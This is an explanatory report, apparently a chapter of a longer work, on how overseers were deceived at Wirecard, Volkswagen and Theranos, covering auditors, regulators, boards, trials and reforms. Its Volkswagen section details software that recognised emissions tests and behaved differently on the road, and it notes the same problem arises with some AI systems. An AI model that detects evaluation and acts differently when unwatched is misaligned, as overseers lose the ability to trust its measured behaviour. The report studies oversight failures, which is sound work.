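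Wirecard was supposed to check the partners' figures at quarterly meetings, and it told KPMG that formal minutes of these meetings existed only from 2018. But on April 23, 2020, four days before the date of KPMG's report, EY handed over minutes for 2016 and 2017. KPMG recorded both Wirecard's statement and the minutes from EY, and said it had not tested the authenticity of anything that arrived that late.

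KPMG could not determine the main question, whether the third-party revenue for 2016 to 2018 existed. Five days before the report's date, Wirecard had told investors that KPMG had found no evidence of manipulated accounts. Wirecard's share price fell by about a quarter when the report came out.

KPMG's work on more recent data shows how a careful investigator can still be misled. Wirecard had moved the third-party business onto its own computer platform during 2019, and it gave KPMG more than 200 million payment records for December. In its interim results, KPMG said it had found no material difference between these records and the partners' statements, and so far had no reason to seriously doubt the records' authenticity. The judges in the Munich criminal trial have since said they found no sign that the business existed. KPMG's comparison could show only that the records and statements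 agreed. KPMG avoided giving false reassurance because it also insisted on evidence from the banks and refused to draw conclusions about earlier years from a single month.

### Two regulators, each waiting for the other

Germany divided the supervision of company accounts between two bodies. The Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel (FREP), a private body funded by a levy on listed companies, examined accounts first. BaFin could ask FREP to examine a company, but normally intervened only after FREP had finished or if the company refused to cooperate.

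FREP selected Wirecard's 2014 accounts through routine sampling, examined them in 2015 and 2016, and found no error. ESMA criticized the examiners for paying too little attention to the money customers and partners owed Wirecard, and for not following up whistleblower and press allegations with enough skepticism.

FREP then did not examine the accounts for 2015, 2016 or 2017. It could select a company because of a specific sign of wrongdoing, or put it in a pool of riskier companies from which it drew at random, regardless of how risky each one was. FREP did not treat the published allegations as grounds for either step, and it missed signals in the international press. BaFin could have requested an examination of those accounts but did not do so until much later, when it asked for the 2017 accounts to be examined. ESMA's reviewers acknowledged the danger of hindsight and said they had tried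 to ignore what came out later. Their criticism still seems fair, because the allegations were public and some had moved the share price sharply.

In 2019, BaFin asked FREP to examine Wirecard's accounts for the first half of 2018. The two bodies did not extend the examination to the third-party business until October, although the press had raised serious doubts about that business early in the year. FREP was also slow to contact people who might have had useful information.

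BaFin could take over an examination early only if it had "substantial doubts" about how FREP was conducting it or about the result. BaFin needed to know what FREP was doing to form such doubts, but confidentiality rules limited what FREP could tell it. ESMA found that BaFin never had enough detail to judge the examination. This was only partly because of the confidentiality rules, as BaFin had also failed to ask FREP for precise information.

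The same difficulty affected every body that might have acted:

| Body | What it could do | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| FREP | Examine the accounts | Had no forensic powers |
| BaFin | Take over from FREP | Needed substantial doubts about work it knew little about |
| Public prosecutor | Run a full forensic investigation | Depended on FREP and BaFin to report suspected crimes |
| Audit Oversight Body | Investigate EY | Could not share its findings on EY with FREP or BaFin |

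FREP and BaFin both had a legal duty to tell the prosecutor if they suspected a crime, but they believed they needed strong evidence first. They may also have lacked the power to demand that evidence from auditors and other outsiders. ESMA did not check whether German law required such strong evidence. If it did not, both bodies could have reported their suspicions with less evidence than they thought they needed.

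Some of the failures had nothing to do with the law. BaFin's accounting team did not know about important press articles, even some that had caused large falls in Wirecard's share price. Other teams at BaFin once failed to pass on a complaint that should have raised doubts about the accounts.

### Whether more money would have helped

After the collapse, many commentators blamed FREP's failure on its small size. It had about 15 staff and a budget of around €6 million a year. But ESMA found that both FREP and BaFin had adequate resources and skilled staff, and had assigned enough people to Wirecard.

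ESMA judged the resources only against the tasks that the two-tier system gave each body, which did not include searching for fraud. A forensic examination of payments in three countries would have cost far more than a normal review. ESMA also recommended that FREP prioritize its most urgent examinations and change its four-year employment contracts, because staff turnover disrupted its work. More staff might therefore have sped up the examination that began in 2019.

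But a lack of money does not explain the most serious errors. Reading the *Financial Times* and forwarding a complaint to colleagues cost little. A larger FREP with the same powers still could not have compelled a bank in Singapore to answer its questions. The stronger argument is that Germany needed to give one body both the authority to investigate and the responsibility for doing so.

### The ministry and the staff who traded

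ESMA also examined whether BaFin was independent enough of the finance ministry, which oversees it. BaFin reported to the ministry on Wirecard often and in detail, sometimes before taking action. ESMA considered this inappropriate because it gave the ministry a chance to object in advance, but found no concrete evidence that the ministry had influenced BaFin's decisions. The German government did support the company. Chancellor Angela Merkel raised Wirecard's plans to enter the Chinese market during a visit to Beijing in September 2019.

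Some members of BaFin's market abuse team, whose information the accounting team relied on, had traded in Wirecard securities. ESMA found no such trading by the accounting team. But BaFin lacked complete information on its employees' shareholdings, so it could not properly police conflicts of interest.

### The short-selling ban

Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price before returning them. They profit if the share price falls, so they have a reason to look for fraud and also to exaggerate it. In 2016 a group of short sellers using the name Zatarra published a long report accusing Wirecard of money laundering. BaFin responded by investigating whether they had manipulated the market.

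The January 2019 articles on Singapore rested partly on documents from Pav Gill, a lawyer who had worked in Wirecard's office there. On February 18, BaFin banned investors from opening or increasing short positions in Wirecard for two months. It had never imposed such a ban on a single company's shares. BaFin said that the falling price threatened confidence in the market. It was also acting on a tip from Wirecard's side, passed on by Munich prosecutors, that short sellers were planning another attack.

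In April, BaFin filed a criminal complaint against two *Financial Times* journalists and several short sellers for suspected market manipulation. Prosecutors dropped the investigation of the journalists in September 2020, after Wirecard had collapsed.

BaFin had some reason to be suspicious. Traders do sometimes coordinate with people who write negative reports, and investigating possible manipulation was part of BaFin's job. ESMA, which EU rules required to consider the ban, gave it a favorable opinion in 2019. BaFin's mistake was to act forcefully on the theory that Wirecard was a victim while the accounting examination moved slowly. Many investors took the ban as a sign that the regulator trusted the company, and it made betting against Wirecard harder just when the evidence of fraud was growing. Insiders, reporters and short sellers did much to expose Wirecard, as they have in many other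 frauds.

### The supervisory board

Markus Braun, the chief executive, owned about 7% of Wirecard, so he could not vote out supervisory board members who opposed him on his own. For years the board made little use of its power to dismiss him or order an investigation. It had no audit committee until 2019, after the company had joined the DAX. One member, Tina Kleingarn, resigned at the end of 2017 after criticizing how the company was governed.

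The board's best decision was to hire KPMG and have it report to the board alone. KPMG warned the board in writing that the company was holding up documents. After KPMG's report came out, the board reduced Braun's responsibilities but left him as chief executive. He resigned on June 19, 2020, the day after EY refused to sign the 2019 accounts. Unlike Enron's directors, Wirecard's board members had not formally approved the central deception, but they had let the managers they should have questioned decide most of what they saw.

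### Sanctions and reforms

In April 2023, Germany's Audit Oversight Body concluded that EY had breached its professional duties in the Wirecard audits for 2016 to 2018. It fined the firm €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audit clients among listed companies and other businesses of public interest, though EY could keep its existing clients. It also fined five individual auditors between €23,000 and €300,000. The loss of new business probably hurt EY more than the fine, which was tiny compared with the missing €1.9 billion.

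BaFin's president lost his job in early 2021, and parliament passed a law that year to strengthen financial supervision. The law ended the two-tier system, and from January 2022 BaFin alone examined company accounts. This removes the "substantial doubts" requirement and makes it harder for one regulator to wait for another. BaFin can now demand information from auditors and other outsiders and, with a court's permission, search premises and seize documents. The law also restricted share trading by BaFin's staff and required large listed companies to have an audit committee.

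The law raised the caps on auditors' liability for negligent work and required listed companies to change their auditor at least every ten years. The ten-year limit would have made little difference at Wirecard, because it would have removed EY at about the time the scheme fell apart. Under the law, companies still pay their own auditors. ESMA had promised to follow up on its recommendations that remained relevant after the reforms, and it published that review in 2024.

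### The trial in Munich

The trial of Braun and two other former managers began in December 2022. Prosecutors say the defendants and their accomplices invented revenue for years while bank loans kept the loss-making company running. The prosecutors put the damage at €3 billion. According to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess in München*, about 50,000 shareholders will probably get nothing back.

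Braun denies guilt and says he was deceived. He says the third-party business was real and that Jan Marsalek, the sales chief who fled in 2020, secretly diverted its profits with others. Oliver Bellenhaus, who ran Wirecard's business in Dubai and is also on trial, has largely confirmed the charges. The third defendant, the former chief accountant, denies taking part.

In September 2026 the judges rejected Braun's account as "speculation", Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess* reported. The presiding judge, Markus Födisch, said that extensive inquiries had produced no evidence that the partner business existed or that anyone had embezzled its profits. According to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Wirecard*, prosecutors are due to give their closing argument on December 10. The judges plan to announce the verdict on January 14, 2027, although the date could slip.

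## Volkswagen's cars that recognised the emissions test

Volkswagen is a German carmaker that also owns Audi and Porsche. From 2009 to 2015 it sold about 585,000 diesel cars in the United States with a defeat device, meaning software or hardware that weakens a vehicle's emission controls outside the official test. The cars passed the test, but on the road they emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal standard, according to *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

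Volkswagen's engineers made cars run differently during emissions tests because they could not control what a regulator's instruments measured, whereas managers at Enron and Wirecard controlled most of what their auditors read. The fullest account is the statement of facts in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*, which Volkswagen accepted as true when it pleaded guilty in 2017. The department and the company negotiated the text, which identifies employees only by letters and covers only US law.

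### Why a car can recognise a published test

Diesel engines produce a lot of nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog. A manufacturer needs a certificate from the EPA to sell a new model in the United States, and a second one from the California Air Resources Board (CARB) to sell it in California. The manufacturer tests the car and sends in the results. The agencies can repeat the test in their own laboratories.

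The emissions test takes place on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place. A driver follows a fixed second-by-second schedule of speeds, which engineers based on a drive through Los Angeles around 1970. Using one schedule makes results comparable between cars and laboratories. Because the schedule is published, manufacturers know what they have to achieve, but they also know exactly what a test looks like. Nobody on a real road reproduces that schedule, and a driver on rollers has no reason to turn the steering wheel.

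Engine software may adjust the emission controls for good reasons, such as protecting a cold engine from damage. US law therefore requires manufacturers to describe and justify each device that does so. A device is illegal if it weakens the controls in normal driving without an accepted reason. This rule depends heavily on manufacturers' honesty, because an agency that repeats the published test will not notice a device that switches itself off during that test.

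### How the software worked

The EPA explained in its notice of violation of September 18, 2015 that Volkswagen's software used the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure to tell whether the car was being tested for emissions. If the readings fitted a test, the emission controls worked fully. Otherwise the software switched to a "road calibration" that made them much less effective.

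Volkswagen gained by this because controlling nitrogen oxides has drawbacks. Some of its cars do it by spraying AdBlue, a mixture of urea and water, into the exhaust. Audi's engineers programmed their 3-liter engine to use less of it on the road. The cars could then have a smaller AdBlue tank, a bigger trunk and longer intervals between services, all of which helped sales.

The work on the smaller, 2-liter engine began in 2006, when supervisors in Volkswagen's engine development department realised they could not build a diesel that would both meet the new US limits and sell well. Their engineers borrowed the idea for the software from Audi. That May, one engineer warned colleagues by email that the Audi function was pure test-cheating and that they absolutely could not use it in the US project. Others objected in the autumn and raised it with the head of the department. He told them to go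 ahead and, in effect, not to get caught.

In 2012, parts began to fail in some customers' cars. The engineers suspected that these cars were staying in test mode on the road, which strained the exhaust system. They explained the problem to two senior supervisors using a document that showed how the software worked, and both told them to destroy the document. The engineers then changed the software so that cars started in road mode and switched to test mode only when they detected a test. They also added the check on the steering wheel, which the head of engine development approved in about April 2013.

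In about 2014, Volkswagen installed the new version of the software in cars already on the road when owners brought them in for maintenance. Employees told regulators and customers that the update would improve the cars. It did reduce strain on the exhaust system, but it did so by making the cars better at detecting emissions tests.

### The on-road study

In the spring of 2013, researchers at West Virginia University measured the exhaust of two Volkswagens on California's roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research group, had commissioned the study because diesels in Europe were emitting far more on the road than in the laboratory. The ICCT hoped that cars built for the stricter US limits would show European lawmakers that clean diesels were feasible. The researchers were not looking for fraud. According to *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future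 In-use Emissions Compliance* (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016), they received about $69,000 for the project.

The team tested a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW. The Jetta stored nitrogen oxides in a trap and then broke them down, while the other two cars used urea to break them down. The researchers installed portable instruments in each car to sample its exhaust on the road. They chose five routes: a highway near Los Angeles, the centers of Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco, and a hilly road up to Mount Baldy. The downtown Los Angeles route included part of the drive on which engineers had based the official test. The researchers also drove the Passat nearly 4,000 km, mostly on highways between California and Washington State.

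CARB tested the two Volkswagens in its own laboratory, and the team used the Passat to check that the portable instruments agreed with the laboratory's. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, reported these results for nitrogen oxides:

| Car | Official test in CARB's laboratory | Five road routes |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | about half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
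| Volkswagen Passat | just over a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW | no test | at or below the limit, but about 10 times on the hilly route |

Testing the same cars in the laboratory and on the road made the comparison strong. A faulty engine should have failed in the laboratory too, and the team had found no fault codes in any of the cars. Diesels usually emit more just after a cold start, but the road tests all began with warm engines, so cold starts could not explain the result either.

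The study did not prove that Volkswagen had cheated. The limit applied only to the official test, and the BMW's result on the hills showed that hard driving could raise emissions greatly. The Passat averaged six times the limit on the long trip but stayed below it on flat stretches at a steady 120 km/h. Thompson and colleagues confined their conclusions to the three cars, which they called Vehicles A, B and C, and did not mention a defeat device in their summary.

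### How California pressed the company

The team presented its data at a workshop at the end of March 2014. Volkswagen's engineers had already heard about the results and set up a task force to prepare answers for the regulators. In April it briefed a supervisor on the fines the company might face for each car if the regulators found the software. The supervisors decided to hide the software while appearing to cooperate.

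CARB, working with the EPA, asked Volkswagen why its cars were so much dirtier on the road. On October 1, 2014, Volkswagen employees blamed driving patterns and technical issues. In December the company announced a voluntary recall to fix the problem. CARB tested recalled cars in the laboratory and on the road and, according to the EPA's notice, found only a limited benefit. CARB then ran more tests to find the technical cause, and asked why the cars' own diagnostic systems had not detected the high emissions. None of Volkswagen's explanations fitted the results.

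Meanwhile, CARB was holding up approval of the 3-liter cars for the 2016 model year until Audi confirmed that they did not have the same problem. On March 24, 2015, Audi employees gave a presentation that left out the defeat device in these cars, and CARB approved them the next day. CARB had doubted the company's word on the smaller engine for a year because road measurements contradicted it, but it had no comparable study of the larger engine to check Audi's assurances against.

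The agencies then threatened to withhold certificates for Volkswagen's other 2016 diesels. US certificates cover a single model year, so the company had to apply again every year. Senior supervisors asked for a briefing and received it on July 27. On August 18 they approved a script for a meeting with CARB the next day, and the script kept the software secret. At the meeting, an employee disobeyed his instructions and told CARB that some of the cars treated their exhaust differently on test rollers than on the road.

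On September 3, a supervisor formally admitted to both agencies that Volkswagen had installed a defeat device, but gave the impression that he had not known about it before. Fifteen days later, about seventeen months after the workshop, the agencies made the case public in the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*.

The threat to the 2016 models probably mattered most, since Volkswagen had withstood questions for more than a year. But the regulators still had not found the software when the employee spoke, and it is unclear how long they would have needed without him. Before 2014, they were a clear example of overseers who were deceived. They had the power to stop the sales and used it once they had evidence that did not come from Volkswagen.

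Around the end of August 2015, an in-house lawyer told engineers that an order to preserve documents was coming and that they should check what they had. Several understood this as advice to delete files. About 40 employees at Volkswagen and Audi deleted thousands of documents, many of which the company later recovered. Volkswagen had already admitted the deception when the EPA accused it, on November 2, of using a defeat device in the 3-liter cars as well. The company publicly denied the new accusation, but Audi conceded it 17 days later.

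Volkswagen agreed to pay $4.3 billion in US criminal and civil penalties, on top of about $11 billion to compensate owners and offset the pollution. It also accepted an independent monitor for up to three years. Volkswagen proposed three candidates, and the U.S. Department of Justice chose among them and could reject them all. To keep the monitor from seeking future work from the company, the agreement barred Volkswagen from hiring the monitor's firm for at least two years after the monitorship ended.

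### Type approval in Europe

European regulators did not uncover the fraud, although Volkswagen sold far more of the affected cars in Europe. To sell a model in the European Union, a carmaker needed type approval. Approval from any one member country's authority was valid in all of them, so the carmaker could choose where to apply. It also chose and paid the technical service, the testing company that carried out or witnessed the emissions test. This was an "auditee pays" arrangement like the one in accounting, except that the carmaker could also choose its regulator.

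A European Parliament committee of inquiry reported in 2017. It criticized the conflict of interest these payments created and found both the European Commission and the member states guilty of maladministration. The Commission's own scientists had measured large gaps between laboratory and road emissions years before the scandal, but many officials had attributed them to an outdated and undemanding laboratory test. EU law had banned defeat devices since 2007, but no national authority had looked for them before the US announcement.

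More evidence came in October 2014, when ICCT (2014) published road data on 15 modern diesel cars, covering 97 trips and more than 140 hours of driving. On average, the cars emitted about seven times the European limit. The European data came from outside organisations, all but one of which took part in the Commission's working group on road tests. The people drafting the new rules therefore had good measurements of the problem, but nobody used them to investigate a manufacturer.

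The payments cannot explain the whole difference, because US manufacturers also ran their own certification tests and Volkswagen passed in both places. The US agencies did better afterwards because they had their own laboratory, repeated the tests and could refuse the next year's certificate. A European type approval did not need yearly renewal, and a national authority that pressed a carmaker hard risked losing that carmaker's business to another country. Several European authorities were closer to knowingly going along than to being deceived, though they knew only about the gap, not about Volkswagen's software.

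### What courts have established about senior leaders

The guilty plea established that the company had committed crimes and that senior employees had directed them. One of these employees managed about 10,000 people. But the statement of facts calls them "supervisors", which it defines as staff below the management board, so it does not show that the board knew about the software. The Volkswagen case is therefore weaker evidence than Enron about what a company's top leaders will do, though it shows that a group of managers below them could deceive regulators for years.

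Martin Winterkorn, the chief executive, resigned within a week of the EPA's notice and has always denied any criminal responsibility. US prosecutors charged him in 2018, but Germany does not extradite its citizens to the United States. His trial in Braunschweig opened in September 2024 and stopped after a few days because he had an accident. The court has since provisionally discontinued the case because he is unfit to stand trial, and it is unclear whether it will resume, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *VW-Dieselskandal* in November 2026. No court has decided whether he knew about the defeat device before the summer of 2015.

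In 2021, after a review by outside lawyers, Volkswagen made the narrower accusation that Winterkorn had failed to find out promptly what was going on after the briefing of July 27, 2015. He denied this but agreed to pay €11.2 million. Even if the accusation was right, it would mean only that he was careless in the last two months of a nine-year scheme, not that he devised it.

Rupert Stadler, who ran Audi and sat on Volkswagen's management board, is the most senior person a court has convicted over the cars. In 2023 he confessed in Munich to letting sales in Europe continue after the scandal broke, although he had reason to suspect that the cars were illegal. The court gave him a suspended sentence for fraud, and he then appealed. His conviction did not cover how the software was invented or the years in which Volkswagen hid it from US regulators.

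In 2025, after a trial of nearly four years, the Braunschweig court convicted four former Volkswagen managers of fraud. It sentenced two to several years in prison and gave the others suspended sentences. The verdicts are under appeal. Four more trials were running there in late November 2026, and the court has scheduled hearings in the last of them until December 2028, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Abschließender VW-Dieselprozess in Braunschweig begonnen*. The six defendants in that trial are accused of knowing about the illegal software and failing to stop production and sales. Prosecutors count more than nine million affected vehicles.

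Other cases have ended without a verdict. In the fourth trial, prosecutors dropped proceedings against eight of the original eleven suspects in return for payments. One of the eight, a former head of Volkswagen's US business, paid €48,500, according to a newspaper report cited by Ostfriesen-Zeitung. More than a decade after the admission, German courts have not settled how far up the company people knew about the software.

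### Road tests and unannounced tests

Regulators had encountered defeat devices before. Volkswagen paid $120,000 in 1974 to settle a US case over devices in its 1973 models. In 1998, makers of heavy truck engines settled a much larger case. The US later required on-road measurements for trucks but continued to certify cars in the laboratory.

A week after its notice to Volkswagen, the EPA told all carmakers that it would add tests designed to find defeat devices, as Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* reported. It did not tell them what the tests would be. Carmakers could still prepare for the published test, which remained the basis for certification, but they could no longer be sure it was the only one. Carder and colleagues later suggested using "surprise" speed schedules for certification too, or ones that regulators update from time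 to time. But a carmaker then cannot know in advance exactly what it has to pass, so an unannounced test works better for finding cars to investigate than as a legal limit.

The new tests helped expose the device in Volkswagen's 3-liter cars within about six weeks, before the company had admitted to it. In January 2017 the EPA accused Fiat Chrysler of hiding software in about 104,000 diesel vehicles, after the same program found high emissions in conditions outside the standard test. Both companies' vehicles had passed the published test. This is good evidence that testing in unannounced conditions can catch a product built to recognise the published test, a problem that also arises with some AI systems.

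The European Union added a road test to type approval in 2017, using portable instruments like those in the West Virginia study. At first, new models could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, and the EU later cut this to 1.43 times. Since September 2020, national authorities have also had to test cars already on the market, and the Commission can run its own checks and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per car. Carmakers still hire the technical services that test new models, so the reforms mostly add a second check without changing the incentives of those who do the first.

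Roadside measurements of passing cars' exhaust have shown much lower nitrogen oxide emissions from diesels approved under the road test than from slightly older ones. Some of the improvement probably came from better technology and fear of another scandal, and researchers cannot easily separate these from the effect of the test. Lower average emissions also do not rule out cheating by a particular manufacturer. In October 2020, ICCT (2020) still listed whether US vehicles had undiscovered defeat devices among the questions that more road data could help to answer.

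## Theranos and its founder's control of the board

Theranos was a California company that sold blood tests to the public from 2013 to 2016. Elizabeth Holmes founded it in 2003, after leaving college in her second year, and ran it until 2018. At its peak, investors valued it at about $9 billion. Holmes said its technology could run hundreds of tests on a few drops of blood from a finger, but the company's own analyzer never ran more than 12 kinds of test for patients.

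In 2022, juries convicted Holmes and Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani, the company's president, of fraud. Much of the evidence comes from their trials, which Judge Jacqueline Nguyen summarized in an appeal opinion reprinted in *Appendix* (2026). There was no official inquiry into Theranos's board like the Senate's into Enron's, so accounts of the directors rely on testimony and on John Carreyrou, the *Wall Street Journal* reporter who exposed the company.

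### What Theranos claimed and what it used

Holmes told investors that a small box called the miniLab could do the work of a full laboratory. The miniLab was not ready in the summer of 2013, shortly before Theranos was to start testing customers of the pharmacy chain Walgreens. Holmes and Balwani instead used an older device, the Edison, which could perform only tests that use antibodies to detect a substance. They also had engineers modify commercial analyzers to accept small samples so that Theranos could offer more finger-prick tests.

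The SEC (2018), in its complaint against Balwani, said which machines ran the more than 200 tests on Theranos's menu:

| Equipment | Kinds of test | Approximate share of the menu |
|---|---|---|
| Edison | 12 at most | 6% |
| Commercial analyzers modified by Theranos | 50 to 60 | 25–30% |
| Standard commercial analyzers or outside laboratories | more than 100 | the rest |

The Edison's share of the tests that patients had is less certain. BioPharma Dive put it at roughly 10%, but it may have been smaller, because Theranos later voided 50,000 to 60,000 Edison results from 2014 and 2015, and its laboratory in Newark, California, ran about 890,000 tests a year.

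Any laboratory may use commercial machines, but Holmes and Balwani hid that Theranos did. According to the SEC, Balwani had laboratory staff enter code names for these machines in the computer system so that other employees would not find out. Modifying the machines did not solve the problems with finger-prick blood. Adam Rosendorff, a former laboratory director, testified that red cells burst more often in such samples, which can distort the results.

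### Holmes's votes and the directors

Holmes held a special class of shares that, from late 2013, carried 100 votes each, while ordinary shares carried one. A founder who owns half of a company on those terms has about 99% of the votes, and would still have a bare majority with only 1% of the shares.

Theranos's directors could still have voted to dismiss Holmes as chief executive, but she could then have used her votes to replace them and take her job back. George Shultz, a director and former secretary of state, later testified that the board never voted on anything because Holmes would do as she decided. She gave up her voting majority only in March 2018, when she settled fraud charges without admitting or denying them, according to the SEC's *Theranos, CEO Holmes, and Former President Balwani Charged With Massive Fraud* (2018). Many technology founders hold similar shares, and it is also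 unsettled whether the boards of AI developers can remove a chief executive.

The other directors included Henry Kissinger, another former secretary of state, a former defense secretary, two former senators and retired military commanders. One of the senators had been a heart surgeon, but none of the directors specialized in laboratory testing. Before he joined the board in 2013, General James Mattis had wanted the military to test the device in the field alongside existing equipment, but that test never took place. Holmes was telling investors that the armed forces had used the device to treat soldiers on the battlefield. Mattis knew that they had not, so an investor who had asked him could have discovered the lie.

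Voting control does not fully explain the board's weakness, because the directors did not remove Holmes when they still could. In 2008, two executives warned them that her revenue forecasts were exaggerated. According to Carreyrou, the directors decided to replace her, but she talked them out of it in a meeting of about two hours and later fired both executives. Holmes's extra votes meant the directors could not remove her after 2013, but they could still have resigned, hired their own experts or gone to a regulator.

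### What Walgreens and investors saw

Walgreens signed a contract in July 2010, after Holmes and Balwani said the miniLab could do about 90% of the tests a large laboratory offered. Holmes had also sent Walgreens what she called independent reports on the technology from three drug companies, including Pfizer. Theranos had written the reports, and Holmes admitted at trial that she had added the companies' logos herself. A Pfizer representative testified that Theranos had been evasive and that the two companies had no meaningful dealings after 2008. The reports looked like outside confirmation, as the trustee's letters did at Wirecard, and a direct call to Pfizer would have exposed them.

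Walgreens hired a laboratory consultant, Kevin Hunter. According to Carreyrou, Theranos would not let him see its laboratory and refused to compare its results for 50 patients with those of Stanford's hospital. Holmes and Balwani then asked Walgreens to keep him out of their meetings. Walgreens, whose executives feared losing the deal to their rival CVS, agreed. Experts at Johns Hopkins University also looked at the technology, but relied on information from Theranos and did not validate the device.

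In July and August 2013, Walgreens executives gave blood in a room where Theranos had displayed its own devices. Employees then secretly ran some of the tests on modified commercial machines. At other demonstrations, the device in front of the guests ran what staff called a "null protocol", which did not test the guests' blood.

The most useful evidence came from Walgreens's own stores, where staff could count the share of customers who needed an ordinary blood draw from a vein. Theranos kept promising to get that share below 10%, but it never fell below 40%. In August 2014 Walgreens cut its target for 2015 from 500 stores to 200, but Holmes kept giving investors forecasts based on 900.

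The managing partner of PFM, a fund that invested in Theranos, went to Walgreens to try a test for himself, and the staff drew blood from his vein. Holmes and Balwani assured him that Theranos had still used its own device. PFM also sent two pages of questions about the technology and was told that it had no limitations.

### A gap between two regulators

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including test kits that manufacturers sell to laboratories. But a laboratory may also design, make and use its own tests. The Conversation explained that the FDA had long chosen not to review these "laboratory-developed tests" before patients used them. This was reasonable for a hospital adapting a test for its own patients, but it let Theranos sell tests through a national pharmacy chain without showing the FDA that they worked.

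The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) licenses laboratories and normally inspects them every two years. Its inspectors check such things as staff qualifications, written procedures and quality control. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, pointed out that routine inspections do not assess whether the tests are accurate. So both agencies could follow their usual practice without either examining the Edison.

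CMS had Theranos inspected in December 2013, about three months after the Walgreens launch. The inspectors found problems that the company said it had fixed, as Nusca reported in *Theranos Practices ‘Pose Immediate Jeopardy to Patient Safety,’ Government Says* (2016). The inspectors saw the commercial machines but not the Edisons, which were in a section called Normandy. Staff there had instructions not to enter or leave during an inspection, according to The Verge (2015). Prosecutors later said Holmes had routed the inspectors away from the company's own devices.

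Inspectors in Arizona later questioned missing data on three instruments at Theranos's other laboratory and accepted the company's corrections. They could not have learned anything about the Edison there, because that laboratory used only conventional machines (Fortune, 2016).

Theranos also avoided using the Edison in proficiency testing, in which a laboratory analyzes samples without knowing the correct results. Mark Pandori, another former laboratory director, testified that Theranos ran these samples on commercial machines, even for tests that it ran on its own devices when testing patients. When staff compared the two types of machine, the results differed substantially. As with Volkswagen's software, the official test did not measure what customers received.

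The gap in the FDA's oversight remains. In 2024 the agency adopted a rule to phase in reviews of laboratory-developed tests, but a federal court in Texas struck it down in March 2025, and the FDA withdrew it that September.

### Cheung, Shultz and Rosendorff

Erika Cheung joined Theranos in October 2013, straight from college. Before testing patients' blood, she ran samples of known concentration through the Edison devices and checked whether the readings fell within an acceptable range. About one check in four failed. Laboratories often set that range at two standard deviations either side of the expected value, so a sound device should fail only about one check in 20. Cheung said staff did not use a device after it failed, but she doubted that switching to another Edison solved the problem when so many were failing.

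Tyler Shultz, George Shultz's grandson, worked at Theranos. He wrote under a false name to New York State's health department about the company's proficiency tests, and an official replied that the practice he described was a form of cheating. In April 2014 he emailed his concerns to Holmes. Balwani replied scornfully, and Shultz resigned. Cheung took her doubts to Balwani, who questioned whether she was qualified to judge, and she left the same month.

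Tyler Shultz also told his grandfather George Shultz, a Theranos director, who sided with Holmes. So at least one director had heard specific warnings from inside the laboratory more than a year before the press reported them. George Shultz lacked the votes to dismiss Holmes, but he could have asked the rest of the board to have the Edison independently tested.

Rosendorff was legally responsible for the laboratory's results. He pressed Holmes and Balwani about the accuracy of the tests and once asked Balwani to take his name off the laboratory's license, according to Dark Daily, a trade publication. He resigned in November 2014. Balwani's dermatologist, Sunil Dhawan, took over as director and visited the laboratory twice. The law required a qualified person to take responsibility, but it did not stop Theranos from replacing a director who objected with one who rarely visited.

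Rosendorff became a source for Carreyrou, who began investigating in early 2015. Holmes and Balwani guessed who was talking, and the company's lawyers threatened to sue. Shultz's parents spent more than $400,000 on lawyers. A stranger handed Cheung a legal threat at an address that few people knew. After Enron, Congress had protected whistleblowers at listed companies, but that protection did not cover employees of private companies like Theranos. In September 2015, Cheung complained to CMS.

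### The 2015 inspection

CMS's inspectors arrived later that month and returned in November. Carreyrou's first article appeared between the two visits, on October 15. A routine inspection was due around then anyway, and CMS's *Proposed Sanctions* (2016) described the inspection as a "recertification and complaint survey". Cheung's complaint therefore probably affected the inspection's scope more than its timing.

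This time the inspectors went through the Edison's records. In October 2014, 29% of its quality checks fell outside Theranos's own limits, and in February 2015 one hormone test failed 87% of its checks, according to Managed Care's *Federal Report*. Theranos had no written quality-control procedure for the Edison until May 2014, eight months after the launch. CMS also found problems with the commercial machines. On one of them, four of five proficiency results for troponin, a sign of heart damage, were unacceptable. Theranos had judged those results against a range drawn from unsuitable data.

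The most serious finding, "immediate jeopardy" to patients' health, concerned hematology, a field that includes blood counts and clotting tests. Business Insider's *'A very damning letter'* reported that only 95 of more than 17,000 laboratories had serious deficiencies in that field. Theranos's Edison device did not perform hematology tests, so the company could say, with some truth, that CMS had reviewed its laboratory's operations, "not its technologies".

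The strongest evidence against the Edison emerged because CMS made Theranos identify which patients the faults might have affected. The company first proposed voiding Edison results only for periods when the standard deviation of ten consecutive quality checks was more than 30% of their average. By that measure, a device could read one sample as 75, 100 and 125 and still pass. CMS rejected the reply, partly because Theranos had not explained how it chose the periods. Kingshuk Das, the new laboratory director, then led a wider review, which found that every Edison result might have affected a patient. He told Holmes that the devices seemed never to have worked, but she blamed how the laboratory had used them. Theranos voided all the Edison results from 2014 and 2015.

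In July 2016 CMS revoked the Newark laboratory's certificate and barred its owners and operators, including Holmes, from running any laboratory for at least two years.

CMS had the same legal powers in 2013 and 2015, but in 2015 its inspectors knew which machines mattered and which records to request. One success is not enough to tell how often a tip will work. CMS also depended on Theranos having recorded its own failed checks. In 2018, when prosecutors demanded the laboratory's database, the company gave them a copy they could not open and took the original out of service four days later. If inspectors had waited until then, they might have found far less.

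### Raising money without public accounts

Theranos raised more than $700 million from late 2013 to 2015 without listing its shares. US companies can raise unlimited sums privately from wealthy people and institutions, and generally do not have to publish accounts unless they have many shareholders. Investors competing to invest in a company also have less leverage to insist on an audit.

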